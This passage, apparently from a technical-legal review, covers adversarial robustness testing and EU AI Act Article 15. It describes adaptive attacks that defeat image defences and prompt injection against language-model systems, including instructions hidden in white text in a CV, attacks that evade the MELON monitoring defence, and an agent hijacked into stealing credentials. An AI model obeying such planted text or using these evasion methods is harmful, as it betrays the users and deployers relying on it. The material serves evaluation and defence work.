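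The size of the drop depended on the training method. A second model fell from 57.18% to 31.32%, and a third only from 50.18% to 39.83%. The defence was much weaker than it appeared, but all three models still resisted some attacks. The exact figures are somewhat uncertain, because a chart in the same preprint gives 56.80% and 26.42% for what seems to be the first model.

Tramèr and colleagues had already described the general problem. They call a loss "consistent" if a higher value always means a stronger attack. If a loss is inconsistent, even a perfect search for its highest value can end at an image that the model classifies correctly. More computing power does not help, so the tester has to use a different loss.

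### The record since 2017

Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten detection methods in 2017, when hardly any designers tested their defences with adaptive attacks. According to Tramèr and his co-authors, about a third did so by 2018 and nearly all by 2020, but defences kept failing.

The 2018 study by Athalye and his co-authors gives the best idea of how common the problem was, because it covered almost every relevant paper at ICLR, a major conference. It examined nine papers that claimed robustness against a white-box attacker without offering a proof. Seven relied on some form of gradient masking, and the study's attacks defeated six of these completely and one partially. The other two used adversarial training, and the attacks did not reduce their accuracy meaningfully below what the designers had claimed.

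In 2020, Tramèr and his co-authors defeated all thirteen defences they examined, although almost all the designers had tested them against adaptive attacks. The researchers chose accepted papers that illustrated different ideas, so the result does not estimate the failure rate for all defences. But they selected the defences before knowing which would fail, and nearly all the designers they contacted acknowledged that the attacks worked.

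The following results all use an L∞ budget of about 8/255:

| Defence | Earlier robust accuracy | After an adaptive attack | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | 50% | 0% | Athalye and colleagues |
| Random resizing and borders | 32.8% | 0% | Athalye and colleagues |
| PixelDefend | 46% | 9% | Athalye and colleagues |
| k-winners-take-all, with adversarial training | 50.0% | 0.16% | Tramèr and colleagues |
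| Error-correcting codes | 57% | Under 5% | Tramèr and colleagues |
| Dummy classes | 58.61% | 29.52% | Yu and colleagues |

Thermometer encoding replaces each brightness value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. Like rounding, this makes the slope zero almost everywhere. K-winners-take-all keeps only the largest values in each layer of the network, so tiny changes to the image make the scores jump. Its designers intended these jumps to spoil gradients. The successful attack smoothed them out by averaging the gradient over 20,000 slightly altered copies of the image at every step.

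Both defences also made adversarial training less effective. Adversarial training alone gave a robust accuracy of about 50% in the 2018 study. Adding thermometer encoding seemed to raise this to 80%, but an adaptive attack reduced it to 30%. Adversarial training needs strong adversarial examples, and a defence that blocks the attack during training leaves the model with weak ones.

Standard tests improved in 2020 with AutoAttack, which lowered nearly all the reported robustness figures that Croce and Hein checked. But the dummy-class results show that a defence can still score well against it without being robust. Nasr and colleagues found the same problem in twelve defences for language models, which the next section covers.

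Adapting the attack also changes the results of privacy tests. In *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, Smith, Torp and Breuer (October 2026) re-tested models against attacks that reconstruct faces from the training data, changing only the attack's loss and step size. On one dataset, measured leakage rose by a factor of 1.16 to 6.59. For one defence, the share of successful reconstructions rose from 10.5% to 69.2%. Torp and colleagues used the standard attack when they measured a 6.5% success rate for one model, so that figure may also be too low.

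### How well AI agents write adaptive attacks

Adaptive attacks have needed experts to design them, which limits how many defences anyone tests. Tramèr and his co-authors argued in 2020 that such attacks "cannot be automated", because no single strategy would have defeated all thirteen defences they studied. Language models that write and run code could change this by designing a new attack for each defence.

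*AutoAdvExBench* measures how well AI agents can break image defences. Carlini and colleagues searched more than 600,000 research papers and found 211 varied image defences with published code. They could get defences from only 46 of these papers to run, which gave 51 implementations because some papers had several. They added 24 simplified defences from an online course. For each defence, the agent receives the code, a perturbation budget and 1,000 images, and has to return altered versions of the images. It succeeds if the model's accuracy on the altered images is less than half its accuracy on the originals.

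The agent works in four steps. It gets the defended model to run, makes it produce usable gradients, tries FGSM, and extends that to PGD. The best agent on the real defences, using the model Claude 3.7 Sonnet, got this far on the 51:

| Step | Defences completed |
|---|---|
| Model runs | 31 |
| Gradients computed | 22 |
| FGSM works | 13 |
| PGD works | 11 |

Its overall success rate was therefore about 21%. An older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, defeated 18 of the 24 course exercises but only 6 of the 51 real defences. Many failures occurred because the code was awkward to work with. For example, no agent defeated any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow library, because the agents kept calling functions that did not exist in it. A provider testing its own recent, documented code would avoid many of these problems.

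The agents also had trouble with masked gradients. One replaced an awkward component with an invented gradient that summed the pixels. The code ran, but the gradient gave no information about where the errors were. A failed attack reported by such an agent is therefore poor evidence that the defence works.

The later ICML 2025 version of *AutoAdvExBench* reports higher rates, with Claude Opus 4 defeating 30% of the real defences and a combination of agents defeating 37%. The highest possible rate may be below 100%, because the benchmark includes some adversarially trained models, whose accuracy may stay above the halfway mark under any attack. These figures are for 2025 models and probably understate what agents can do in late 2026, because newer models are better at programming. For attacks on language models, *Claudini* (2026) reports that AI agents devised algorithms that outperformed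 more than 30 existing ones.

Cheap automated attacks would help both providers and attackers. Attacking a defence in the original benchmark cost between $0.51 and $3.74, so a provider could afford to repeat the test after every update, and so could an outsider with the same code.

### Why the same mistake keeps happening

Attackers have an advantage because they can study a finished defence before choosing how to attack it. They need to find only one method that works to disprove the designer's claim, which covers every method within the threat model, including those that nobody has invented yet.

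Designers usually test their own work as well. Someone who has spent months on a defence will readily take a failed attack as evidence that the defence works, and may stop testing. Some designers ran their attacks for too few steps, 20 to 40 for k-winners-take-all and 10 for another defence. Others reused an attack that had defeated an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. Tramèr and his co-authors partly blame the papers that break defences, which tend to present only the final, successful attack and not how the attackers found it or what they tried first.

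Independent checks of defences are rare because they bring researchers little credit. Carlini and his co-authors note that researchers typically do not regard breaking a single defence as a research contribution, so those who publish attacks break eight or more at once. A defence left out of these batches may keep its good score only because nobody has attacked it.

Fixed benchmarks add a selection effect. Suppose researchers try 200 ideas, of which 10 improve robustness. If all 10 score well on AutoAttack, and 10% of the other 190 also score well because they happen to hinder the attack, 19 of the 29 high scores will be false. This can happen without cheating if researchers publish only the high scores. Yu and his co-authors describe dummy-class defences as strategically exploiting AutoAttack's weakness, but their results do not show that the designers intended this.

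### Two objections

The first objection is that white-box access is unrealistic, so a defence that fails against a white-box attacker might still be useful against a weaker one. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) called it an open question whether defences broken by white-box attacks could withstand adaptive black-box ones. But the designers of the defences tested in the 2018 and 2020 studies had claimed white-box robustness, and the attackers kept to the threat models those designers had chosen. A designer can claim only black-box robustness, but then has to test against black-box attacks adapted to the defence.

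Gradient masking is also a poor defence against black-box attackers, because they do not use gradients. In the rounding example, anyone who can submit 0.56 and see the answer will discover the error.

Athalye and his co-authors reject the argument that a defence is worthwhile if it makes attacks slower. They say robustness has not increased if finding an adversarial example takes ten seconds instead of one. Nasr and his co-authors similarly say that a defence that a cluster of graphics processors can break in 24 hours does not provide real computational security. The computing time an attack needs still matters for the risk assessment under Article 15. A day of computing per image would deter an attacker who needs thousands of images, but it would barely slow down one who needs a single reusable sticker.

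The second objection is that no designer could ever satisfy the demand for adaptive attacks, because however many attacks fail, a critic can ask for one more. Failed attacks never prove that a defence is robust. Only certified robustness does, and only within a stated budget. But failed attacks can still be good evidence if capable people have tried hard to succeed. The two adversarially trained defences in the 2018 study withstood attacks by the same researchers who defeated the others, so the standard can be met.

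A tester can reasonably stop when more steps, new starting points and different kinds of attack no longer reduce robust accuracy, because continuing in the same way is unlikely to reveal much. Stopping earlier is risky, since Tramèr and his co-authors note that repeating an attack from new random starting points can lower accuracy by 10% or more. An independent attempt to break the defence is also more useful than another round of testing by its designers.

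### Checks for a sound evaluation

Athalye and his co-authors list five signs that a search has failed because of masked gradients:

| Sign | Why it is suspicious |
|---|---|
| A one-step attack works better than one with many steps | Extra steps should help the attacker |
| A black-box attack works better than a white-box one | A white-box attacker can also use every black-box method |
| An unlimited budget does not bring 100% success | The attacker could replace the whole image |
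| Random changes find errors that gradients miss | Gradients should guide the search better than chance |
| A larger budget does not bring more successes | It permits every change that the smaller one did, and more |

The third sign was present in the defence based on error-correcting codes, which combines several networks so that mistakes by a few of them should not change the final answer. Its designers reported an accuracy of nearly 40% at an L∞ budget of 0.5, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. An attacker with that budget can make all images identical by turning every pixel the same grey, so a model with ten equally common classes can be right only 10% of the time. A needless chain of logarithms had made the gradients unstable, and removing it was the first step in the successful attack. The designers had taken the fall in accuracy at larger budgets as evidence that the defence did not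 mask gradients.

A defence can show none of these signs and still fail. Tramèr and his co-authors found no clear warnings in the published tests of the noise-based detector that they later evaded completely. Their own advice is about how to build a better attack:

- Start with the simplest attack that covers the whole defence, including any step that cleans the input.
- Find the component that the defence depends on most, and concentrate on it.
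- Check that a higher loss really means a stronger attack.
- Try different search methods, including some without gradients, and run them until they stop improving.

Athalye and his co-authors add that designers should state a precise claim, such as 90% accuracy at a budget of 0.031 against a white-box attacker, and publish the code and the trained model. Designers should run the adaptive attack after the design is final. If they change the defence in response, they need a new attack on the new version, much as a developer who has tuned a model on its test set needs fresh test data.

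In a September 2026 preprint, *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, Habibi, Ziu and colleagues describe a network built from units that behave like coupled oscillators with random starting states. They report 76.63% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, without adversarial training. To look for gradient masking, they used PGD, Square Attack, transferred examples, random noise and a version of AutoAttack that averages over 20 random runs. These checks are more thorough than many that later proved misleading. But apart from the averaging, which allows for randomness, they are general-purpose tests, and the designers ran them themselves. An outside attack aimed at the oscillators would be a much harder test of the reported accuracy.

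## Attacks on systems built on language models

Most of the defences described so far protect image classifiers. Large language models, which write text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word, have a further weakness because they follow instructions, and an attacker can put instructions in the material they read.

Suppose an employer uses a language model to rank job applications. For each applicant, the software joins the provider's instructions, the job description and the CV into one long text and prompts the model for a score from 0 to 100. The software can mark where the CV begins, and developers can train the model to treat everything after the mark as data. But the model processes the whole text in the same way, so it separates instructions from data only as far as it has learned to. If the CV contains a sentence asking for a high score, the model may follow that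 instruction. An applicant with a word processor and no knowledge of gradients can write the sentence in white on a white page, where a recruiter won't see it but the software will still extract it.

### Direct and indirect injection

CEN-CENELEC's draft standard prEN 18282 defines two kinds of prompt injection. In direct prompt injection (3.2.15), an attacker gives instructions straight to the AI system to make it behave contrary to its intended use. In indirect prompt injection (3.2.20), the attacker embeds the instructions in data that the system processes later, such as documents or web pages.

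The hidden sentence in the CV is an indirect injection because the recruiter is the user and the system reads the CV for them. The injection would be direct if the applicant typed the same sentence into a chatbot that conducts first interviews. The classification is less clear when applicants upload their own CVs to a portal, since the attacker is then also the person interacting with the system.

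Article 15(5) does not mention prompt injection, but it covers inputs designed to make the model "make a mistake", and ranking a weak applicant first because of a hidden sentence seems to be one. One could object that the model only followed an instruction, as its developers had trained it to, and that the fault lies in software that mixes instructions with data. Under the test proposed earlier, however, the ranking is a mistake if the model would also be wrong about an honest applicant with the same data. A security researcher might quote an injection in her CV as an example of her work. If the model ranked her first because of the quotation, it would have misjudged an honest applicant, so the same sentence planted on purpose is an adversarial example in the Act's sense.

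Direct injection is harder to classify. If an applicant persuades the interview chatbot to reveal its scoring instructions, its output may be accurate, and the only mistake is the disclosure. The draft standard would treat this as a confidentiality attack, because its definition of those attacks includes extracting system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. The general duty to resist unauthorised third parties still applies in both cases, however the attack is classified.

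The CEN-CENELEC draft defines an adversarial example in terms of a "small perturbation", which fits prompt injection poorly. The draft covers threats to generative AI in clause 10.6, separately from adversarial attacks and model evasion in clause 10.3. Clause 10.3 has subsections on preventing, detecting, responding to, resolving and controlling attacks, while clause 10.6 is about a page long and has no subsections.

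### The study of twelve defences

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues tested twelve published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks. Most of the designers had reported attack success rates near zero, but they had typically tested against a fixed list of known attacks or a general-purpose search with little computing power. The team's adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

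| Kind of defence | How it works | Success of the adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting (Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO) | Marks off text, repeats the user's request, or adds an optimised instruction | 95% to 99% |
| Training (Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign) | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% to 100% |
| Filtering (Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard, Model Armor) | A separate detector blocks suspicious text | 71% for PIGuard, 90% to 94% for the others |
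| Secret checks (Data Sentinel, MELON) | Uses a hidden task to see whether the input has taken control | Every case for Data Sentinel, 95% for MELON |

The automated attacks all repeatedly propose texts, score their effect on the defended system, and use the best attempts to make new ones. In the search attack, one language model rewrites earlier attempts and another rates the results from 1 to 10, with up to 800 queries per scenario. In the reinforcement-learning attack, the model that writes the texts is trained on its successes.

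Nasr and colleagues attacked eight of the defences using 80 cases from AgentDojo. This benchmark tests AI agents, which can take actions such as sending messages, as they work through a user's tasks while reading text that an attacker has planted. The results for GPT-5 Mini without any added defence show how misleading a fixed test can be. AgentDojo's standard attack never succeeded against it, but the search attack succeeded in 75% of cases.

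An attacker can adapt to the MELON defence, which runs the agent a second time with a harmless request to summarise what it has read and raises an alarm if both runs take the same action. On one model, the search attack succeeded 76% of the time without a description of MELON. When the attack was given one, it found texts that took effect only during the user's real task, and its success rate rose to 95%.

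Nasr and colleagues also held a competition with 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. More than 500 people took part. They wrote texts for an agent to read, watched what it did and revised their attempts, and they defeated every challenge. On 29 scenarios that the search attack also tried, the search succeeded on 69%, while at least one person succeeded on every one. This comparison favours the people because it sets their combined attempts against a single run of the search. Of the three people who attempted all 29, the best succeeded on 75% and the other two did worse than the search.

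The results do not reliably rank the defences. Nasr and colleagues kept each designer's own benchmark where they could and chose the attack they thought most likely to work, so "success" means different things in different rows. An attack on StruQ succeeded if it made the model produce a fixed phrase, while an attack on Data Sentinel had to switch the model to another task without being detected.

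The competition's success rates are even harder to compare, because each is a share of all submissions and so depends on who took part and how often they repeated a text that worked. In one pair of challenges, 9.3% of submissions succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash alone and 23.8% against the same model protected by the PromptGuard filter, though the filter probably did not help the attackers.

### Why text is harder to test than images

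Text has no natural measure of distance like the one used to set the perturbation budget in image tests. The earlier attacks on text had to preserve its meaning, but a prompt injection is meant to add new meaning. A tester can limit the injection's length or require that a recruiter would not notice it, but neither limit produces a robustness curve that two laboratories could compare.

Automated search is also much weaker against language models than against image models. PGD finds errors in image models faster than any person could, but for language models the gradient is only a rough guide to which word to try next. One well-known gradient attack, GCG, uses 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to optimise a 20-token ending (tokens are words or parts of words). Nasr and colleagues still consider gradient attacks on language models unreliable and generally recommend searching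 in the text itself. A failed automated attack is therefore weaker evidence of robustness for language models than for image models, which is why human testers matter so much.

Testers also have to decide whether an attack worked. In image tests, they compare the model's answer with a known label. For open-ended text, they often use another language model as a judge, and an attack can fool the judge instead of the target. In the tests on StruQ, the attacking model raised its score by repeating a phrase many times, without exposing a real weakness in the defence. Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand for this reason.

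A CV-ranking system is easier to test than most, because the tester can score the same CV with and without the planted text. The tester needs to repeat both runs, since a language model can score the same CV differently each time. If the score of an unaltered CV ranges from 55 to 65, a rise from 60 to 64 could be ordinary variation.

A large collection of attacks may also contain little variety. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports that training on more injection attacks left agents easier to hijack, and that a larger set of attacks from testers may be one attack repeated many times. A provider who says its product withstood 10,000 injections should say how many different methods they used.

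### Results for current models

Developers now publish prompt injection results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. These results should include the number of attempts the attacker made. For Claude Opus 4.5, released by Anthropic in November 2025, The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives attack success rates of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for 100.

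The later figures come from several tests. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the July system card for Claude Opus 5. TechFeed reports that the benchmark behind those figures has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, and that Anthropic developed it with the security company Gray Swan, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In December, Gray Swan launched a public tracker, whose results appear in iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* covers OpenAI's tests, and VentureBeat reported on Anthropic's earlier system cards.

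| Model and test (2026) | One attempt | Several attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon, Gray Swan tracker, December | – | 2.3% within 15 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, same tracker | – | 94.3% within 15 |
| Claude Opus 5, joint benchmark, July | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, same benchmark | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, same benchmark | – | 20.0% within 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's indirect tests, August | 3.77% | – |
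| Claude Opus 4.8, adaptive attacks on coding, May | 7.03% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6, control of a graphical interface, February | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 |

The Claude figures for coding and the graphical interface were measured without extra safeguards. With these safeguards, the attack success rate fell to 2.09% for one attempt against Opus 4.8 and to 57.1% within 200 attempts against Opus 4.6. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts against Opus 4.6 succeeded even without the safeguards, so the setting can affect the success rate more than the model does.

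*GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that 97.13% of indirect injection attacks on GPT-6 Sol, a newer OpenAI model, failed. If OpenAI counted single attempts, as it did for GPT-5.6 Sol, about 2.9% of attempts succeeded.

The best models have clearly improved, but the lowest attack success rates probably overstate their robustness. A benchmark with 1,130 prepared attacks resembles the fixed tests that misled the designers of the twelve defences. In coding tasks, an adaptive attacker succeeded against Opus 4.8 on 7.03% of single attempts, about 14 times the success rate against that model on the joint benchmark. The tasks differ, so adaptation may explain only part of the gap. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. Even if those scenarios were a random sample,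 the true failure rate could still be about 2% of scenarios. The meaning of the result also depends on how many attempts each scenario allowed.

Even a low success rate can let several attacks through if many people try. If 10,000 applicants hid an instruction in their CVs and each had a 0.2% chance of success, about 20 would get an undeserved score. The joint benchmark covers coding and the use of software tools and graphical interfaces rather than CV ranking, so the rate for a CV-ranking product could be much higher or lower.

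### Limiting what injected text can do

Some designs limit the consequences if the model obeys injected text. In a plan-then-execute system such as CaMeL, the software fixes the sequence of actions from the user's request before it reads any untrusted data. If the plan is to read a CV and record a score, text in the CV cannot add a step that emails other applicants' files to a stranger. Microsoft's FIDES uses information-flow control, which tracks where data came from and restricts what untrusted data can influence. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes it as preventing indirect injection deterministically, meaning by fixed rules rather than the model's judgement.

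Nasr and colleagues left plan-then-execute designs out of their tests because the attacks were bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. They note that such designs suit only a limited range of tasks and noticeably reduce what an agent can do, but they give no figure for the reduction. They did measure how the defences they tested affected ordinary tasks. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the agent completed 74% of these tasks with no defence, 58% with MELON and 39% with PIGuard. PIGuard was the hardest filter to defeat, but it blocked a great deal of legitimate work.

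For ranking CVs, a fixed plan solves only part of the problem. It protects the sequence of actions, but the applicant wants to change the score, which has to depend on the CV. The provider could have the model extract qualifications and years of experience into a form, and have ordinary code calculate the score. An injected request for a high score would then have no direct effect, although the applicant could still try to make the model record a degree they do not have. Processing each CV separately would stop one applicant's text from lowering another's score, and reading only text that is visible on the page would exclude instructions written in white on a white background. These measures would make the system less flexible, for example with unusual careers that do not fit the form.

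### Whether Article 15 suits AI agents

Attacks can do more harm when the system can take actions. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) describe an attack in which hidden instructions on a website led Google's Antigravity agent to steal a user's credentials and code. They argue that Article 15(5)'s list of vulnerabilities suits agents poorly. The list mostly covers tampering with data, models or inputs at particular points, while an agent can carry out a harmful plan over a long period or combine steps that each look harmless.

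The list of attacks in Article 15(5) is not exhaustive, because it says only that technical solutions "shall include, where appropriate" measures against them. The general duty in the paragraph's first sentence also applies to attacks that the list leaves out. Gardhouse and colleagues accept that Article 15 is broad enough to cover many forms of manipulation, and that the duty to assess foreseeable misuse under Article 9 fills part of the gap.

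The reply seems legally correct for hijacked agents, because the planted text is an input designed to cause a mistake, even if the harm comes 20 steps later. The reply does not apply when an operator uses their own agent for an attack, because no third party has interfered with the agent.

The criticism is stronger in practice. The draft standard organises its measures around the Act's list, and its clause on generative AI is short. A provider who follows the finished standard will get a presumption of conformity only for what the standard covers, and may have to devise its own tests for agents. Gardhouse and colleagues also note that deployers have comparatively light duties, even though they choose an agent's tools and permissions, which largely determine what a hijacker could do.

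Article 15 applies to an agent only if it is high-risk. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that, under the Commission's draft guidelines, a general-purpose system counts as high-risk unless its provider consistently excludes high-risk uses in the instructions, contracts and terms of service. A disclaimer is not enough if the other materials indicate that such uses are feasible and foreseeable. A provider that advertises its general office assistant as able to help shortlist job candidates could therefore have to comply with Article 15.

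### Adversarial testing under Article 55

Article 15 requires resilience but does not expressly require adversarial testing. Article 55(1)(a) does, for providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, broadly the most capable models. These providers must evaluate their models using standardised methods that reflect the state of the art, including by "conducting and documenting adversarial testing".

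These tests are meant to identify and reduce systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks to the EU market, public health, safety, fundamental rights or society. The voluntary Code of Practice for these providers lists four that they must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; offensive cyber operations; and harmful manipulation. It also calls for evaluations of models combined with tools, so the tests can cover agents. However, a developer could test for all four risks thoroughly without checking whether a sentence hidden in a CV moves it up a shortlist.

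A recruitment-software company that builds on such a model therefore cannot substitute the developer's tests for its own. The developer must give the company enough information for a "good understanding" of the model's capabilities and limitations, though Gardhouse and colleagues find this duty underspecified. The developer also cannot anticipate the company's instructions, document formats and scoring method, all of which affect whether an injection works. Under Article 15, the company must show that the complete system is resilient, including the parts the developer has not seen.

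## Adversarial training and certified robustness

A provider that has to show its system is resilient needs defences that still work when the attacker knows about them. For classifiers, two approaches have the best record. Adversarial training generates adversarial examples during training and teaches the model to classify them correctly. It held up in 2018, when adaptive attacks broke most other defences. Certified defences come with a proof that no change to a given input within a stated size limit will alter the model's answer. A valid proof holds whatever attack is used, but the proofs cover only small changes.

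### How adversarial training works

Ordinary training looks for parameters that make the loss small on the training images. Adversarial training looks for parameters that make it small on the worst permitted version of each image. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, write this goal as a minimum over a maximum, which in simplified notation is:

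min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(f(x + δ), y) ]

Here θ stands for the parameters of the model f, x is a training image with correct class y, and δ is the change to the image. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem and the outer minimum is the designer's. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so training uses PGD to approximate it:

1. Take a batch of training images and add a small random change to each.
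2. Keep the parameters fixed and run PGD, typically for ten steps, to raise the loss.
3. Keep the altered images fixed and shift the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss.
4. Start again with the next batch.

The computer has to generate new adversarial examples for every batch, because each change to the parameters also changes which inputs fool the model. This makes training computationally intensive. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a training step with a ten-step attack takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

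A rough count of the computation explains the figure. Suppose that running the model, tracing the loss back through the network, and calculating the gradient for the parameters each take one unit of compute. An ordinary training step then takes three units. An attack step takes two, because it does not need the gradient for the parameters. Ten attack steps take 20 units, and updating the model on both the clean and the altered images takes six more, for a total of 26 units instead of three.

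Many current methods use both the clean and the altered image because of TRADES, a loss that adds the ordinary loss on the clean image to a penalty for giving different answers on the two images. The designer chooses how much to favour robustness by setting the weight on the penalty.

Adversarially trained models also tend to overfit. Their robustness on test images can start to fall while the training loss is still improving. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) describes synthetic data as arguably the most effective remedy so far. A diffusion model, which works by gradually removing noise, generates millions of new training images, so the classifier sees each one less often.

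### RobustBench since 2017

RobustBench lists results for CIFAR-10 at an L∞ budget of 8/255. These entries trace the main advances up to its standings of April 2026:

| Year | What was new | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Training with PGD (Madry and colleagues) | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | TRADES loss | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| 2019 | Extra unlabelled images | 89.69% | 59.53% |
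| 2020 | A much larger network, also with extra images | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2023 | 50 million synthetic images | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 2024 | 300 million synthetic images (Bartoldson and colleagues) | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| – | Ordinary training, for comparison | 94.78% | 0% |

Robust accuracy rose by almost 30 percentage points in seven years, but the best model still fails on more than a quarter of the images. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of ten, the most robust model in RobustBench has a robust accuracy of 42.66% and a clean accuracy of 75.22%.

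MeanSparse adds an operation to a trained model that suppresses small variations in its internal values. Added to Bartoldson and colleagues' 2024 network, it scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would put it ahead of the original network's 73.71%. But APGD combined with BPDA, the method for getting past masked gradients, reduced its score to 73.10%. The two other MeanSparse entries for which RobustBench gives such a result also fell below their original networks. One fell from 72.08% to 68.94%, compared with 71.07% for the original, and the CIFAR-100 version fell from 44.78% to 42.25%, compared with 42.66%. The gains under AutoAttack seem to have come from hindering the attack.

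The ImageNet figures use a smaller perturbation budget of 4/255. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a study of how much clean accuracy models lose in exchange for robustness, reports that the ImageNet leader under AutoAttack is also a MeanSparse model, with 62.12% robust and 78.80% clean accuracy. An adaptive attack might lower its robust accuracy too.

*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for four ImageNet models without MeanSparse. The best, Swin-L, had a robust accuracy of 62.3% and a clean accuracy of 79.7%, while a smaller network, ResNet-101, had 42.2% and 71.0%. These figures come from a sample of 1,000 images, so they could be off by about three points, and Swin-L and the MeanSparse model are too close to rank.

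No model newer than 2024 appears among the CIFAR-10 leaders, but research has continued. Huang and colleagues train a classifier so that its internal representation of an altered image resembles a diffusion model's representation of the same image. They report consistent improvements in clean and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet when they combine this method with synthetic images.

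The 76.63% that Habibi and colleagues report for their oscillator network, mentioned earlier, is higher than these results but not comparable with them. RobustBench excludes defences that, like this one, rely on randomness when in use, because adaptive attacks have often broken them. Habibi and colleagues therefore compare their network with other randomised defences, the best of which scored 71.29% in a similar test. The network avoids the heavy computation of adversarial training, but its clean accuracy is lower than that of large adversarially trained models. Its robustness also fell sharply when they let each oscillator move in four dimensions instead of two, so the result looks fragile.

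### How far more data and computing power can go

Since larger networks and more images have helped so much, it is natural to ask whether still more would solve the problem. Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images of varying quality. They then fitted formulas to the results. For perfect synthetic images, one of these formulas is

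loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants estimated from the experiments. A larger N or D shrinks one of the first two terms, but E remains however large the network and the dataset become. On this estimate, robust accuracy levels off at about 90%.

Even matching human performance is out of practical reach. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that it would take about 10³⁰ calculations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the graphics processors available in 2024. Their best model needed a little over 10²¹. Extrapolating across nine orders of magnitude is very uncertain, but scaling alone would be a realistic plan only if the estimate were too high by a huge factor.

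They had more immediate success using computing power more efficiently. Their formulas indicated that the previous record holder was too large for the amount of data it was trained on. A network with less than a third as many parameters, trained on more images with the same amount of computing power, beat it by about one percentage point.

To find out why accuracy might stop at 90%, they examined the 2,629 test images on which AutoAttack fooled their best model. Three members of the team and GPT-4 tried to classify the altered images. The people got about 64% right on average. If they had also correctly classified all 7,371 images that the model got right, their accuracy on the full set would have been 90.46%.

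Some of the altered images no longer matched their labels. Bartoldson and colleagues counted an image as valid if at least two of the four classifiers got it right, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. For 39% of these, most of the people made the same mistake as the model because the attack had changed what the image showed, for example by making a horse look like another animal. Without the invalid images, the model's robust accuracy was 79.49% and the estimate for people was 96.46%.

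The formula and the people both gave 90%, which is suggestive but could be partly luck. The study had only three people, all of them authors, and nobody designed the images specifically to fool people. The invalid images are stronger evidence, because they show that a budget of 8/255 on such small pictures sometimes lets an attacker change the correct answer, as in the earlier example of the one-pixel-wide hairline fracture. A tester who keeps the original label then counts a reasonable answer as an error. A provider should have people look at a sample of the successful attacks before it treats robust accuracy as a measure of the model alone.

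### Whether robustness must cost accuracy

Adversarially trained models are usually less accurate on ordinary inputs. Designers rarely report by how much, because they compare their models with other robust ones. Bunzel compared 186 models from RobustBench with ordinary models. For 90 of them, he found a published accuracy for an ordinary model of exactly the same design:

| Test | Models compared | Average difference in clean accuracy |
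|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L2 budget 0.5 | 9 | −4.0 points |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ budget 8/255 | 41 | −7.9 points |
| ImageNet, L∞ budget 4/255 | 30 | −8.5 points |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ budget 8/255 | 10 | −14.0 points |

These averages include models from as early as 2018, so they overstate how much the best current methods reduce clean accuracy. But many of the robust models had extra training images, which also improve clean accuracy, so a comparison with ordinary models trained on the same data might show a larger reduction. Bunzel took the ordinary models' accuracy from published sources, so differences in training methods also affect the result.

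Researchers disagree about whether this cost is unavoidable. Tsipras and colleagues argued in 2019 that for some kinds of data it is, and a simplified version of their argument shows why. Suppose a model can use two sources of evidence:

- One strong feature points to the correct class 95% of the time, and the attacker cannot change it.
- Each of 10,000 weak features has an average value of 0.03 in the direction of the correct class, with random variation of 1. A single one is almost useless, but the average of all 10,000 varies by only 0.01, so it points the right way about 99.9% of the time.

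An attacker who can shift each weak feature by 0.06 can change its average from +0.03 to −0.03. The accuracy of a model that relies on the weak features then falls from 99.9% to 0.1%. A model that uses only the strong feature stays at 95% with or without the attack. In this example, a designer cannot have both 99.9% clean accuracy and good robust accuracy, even with unlimited data and computing power. The weak features are the same kind of useful but fragile pattern that Ilyas and colleagues found in photographs.

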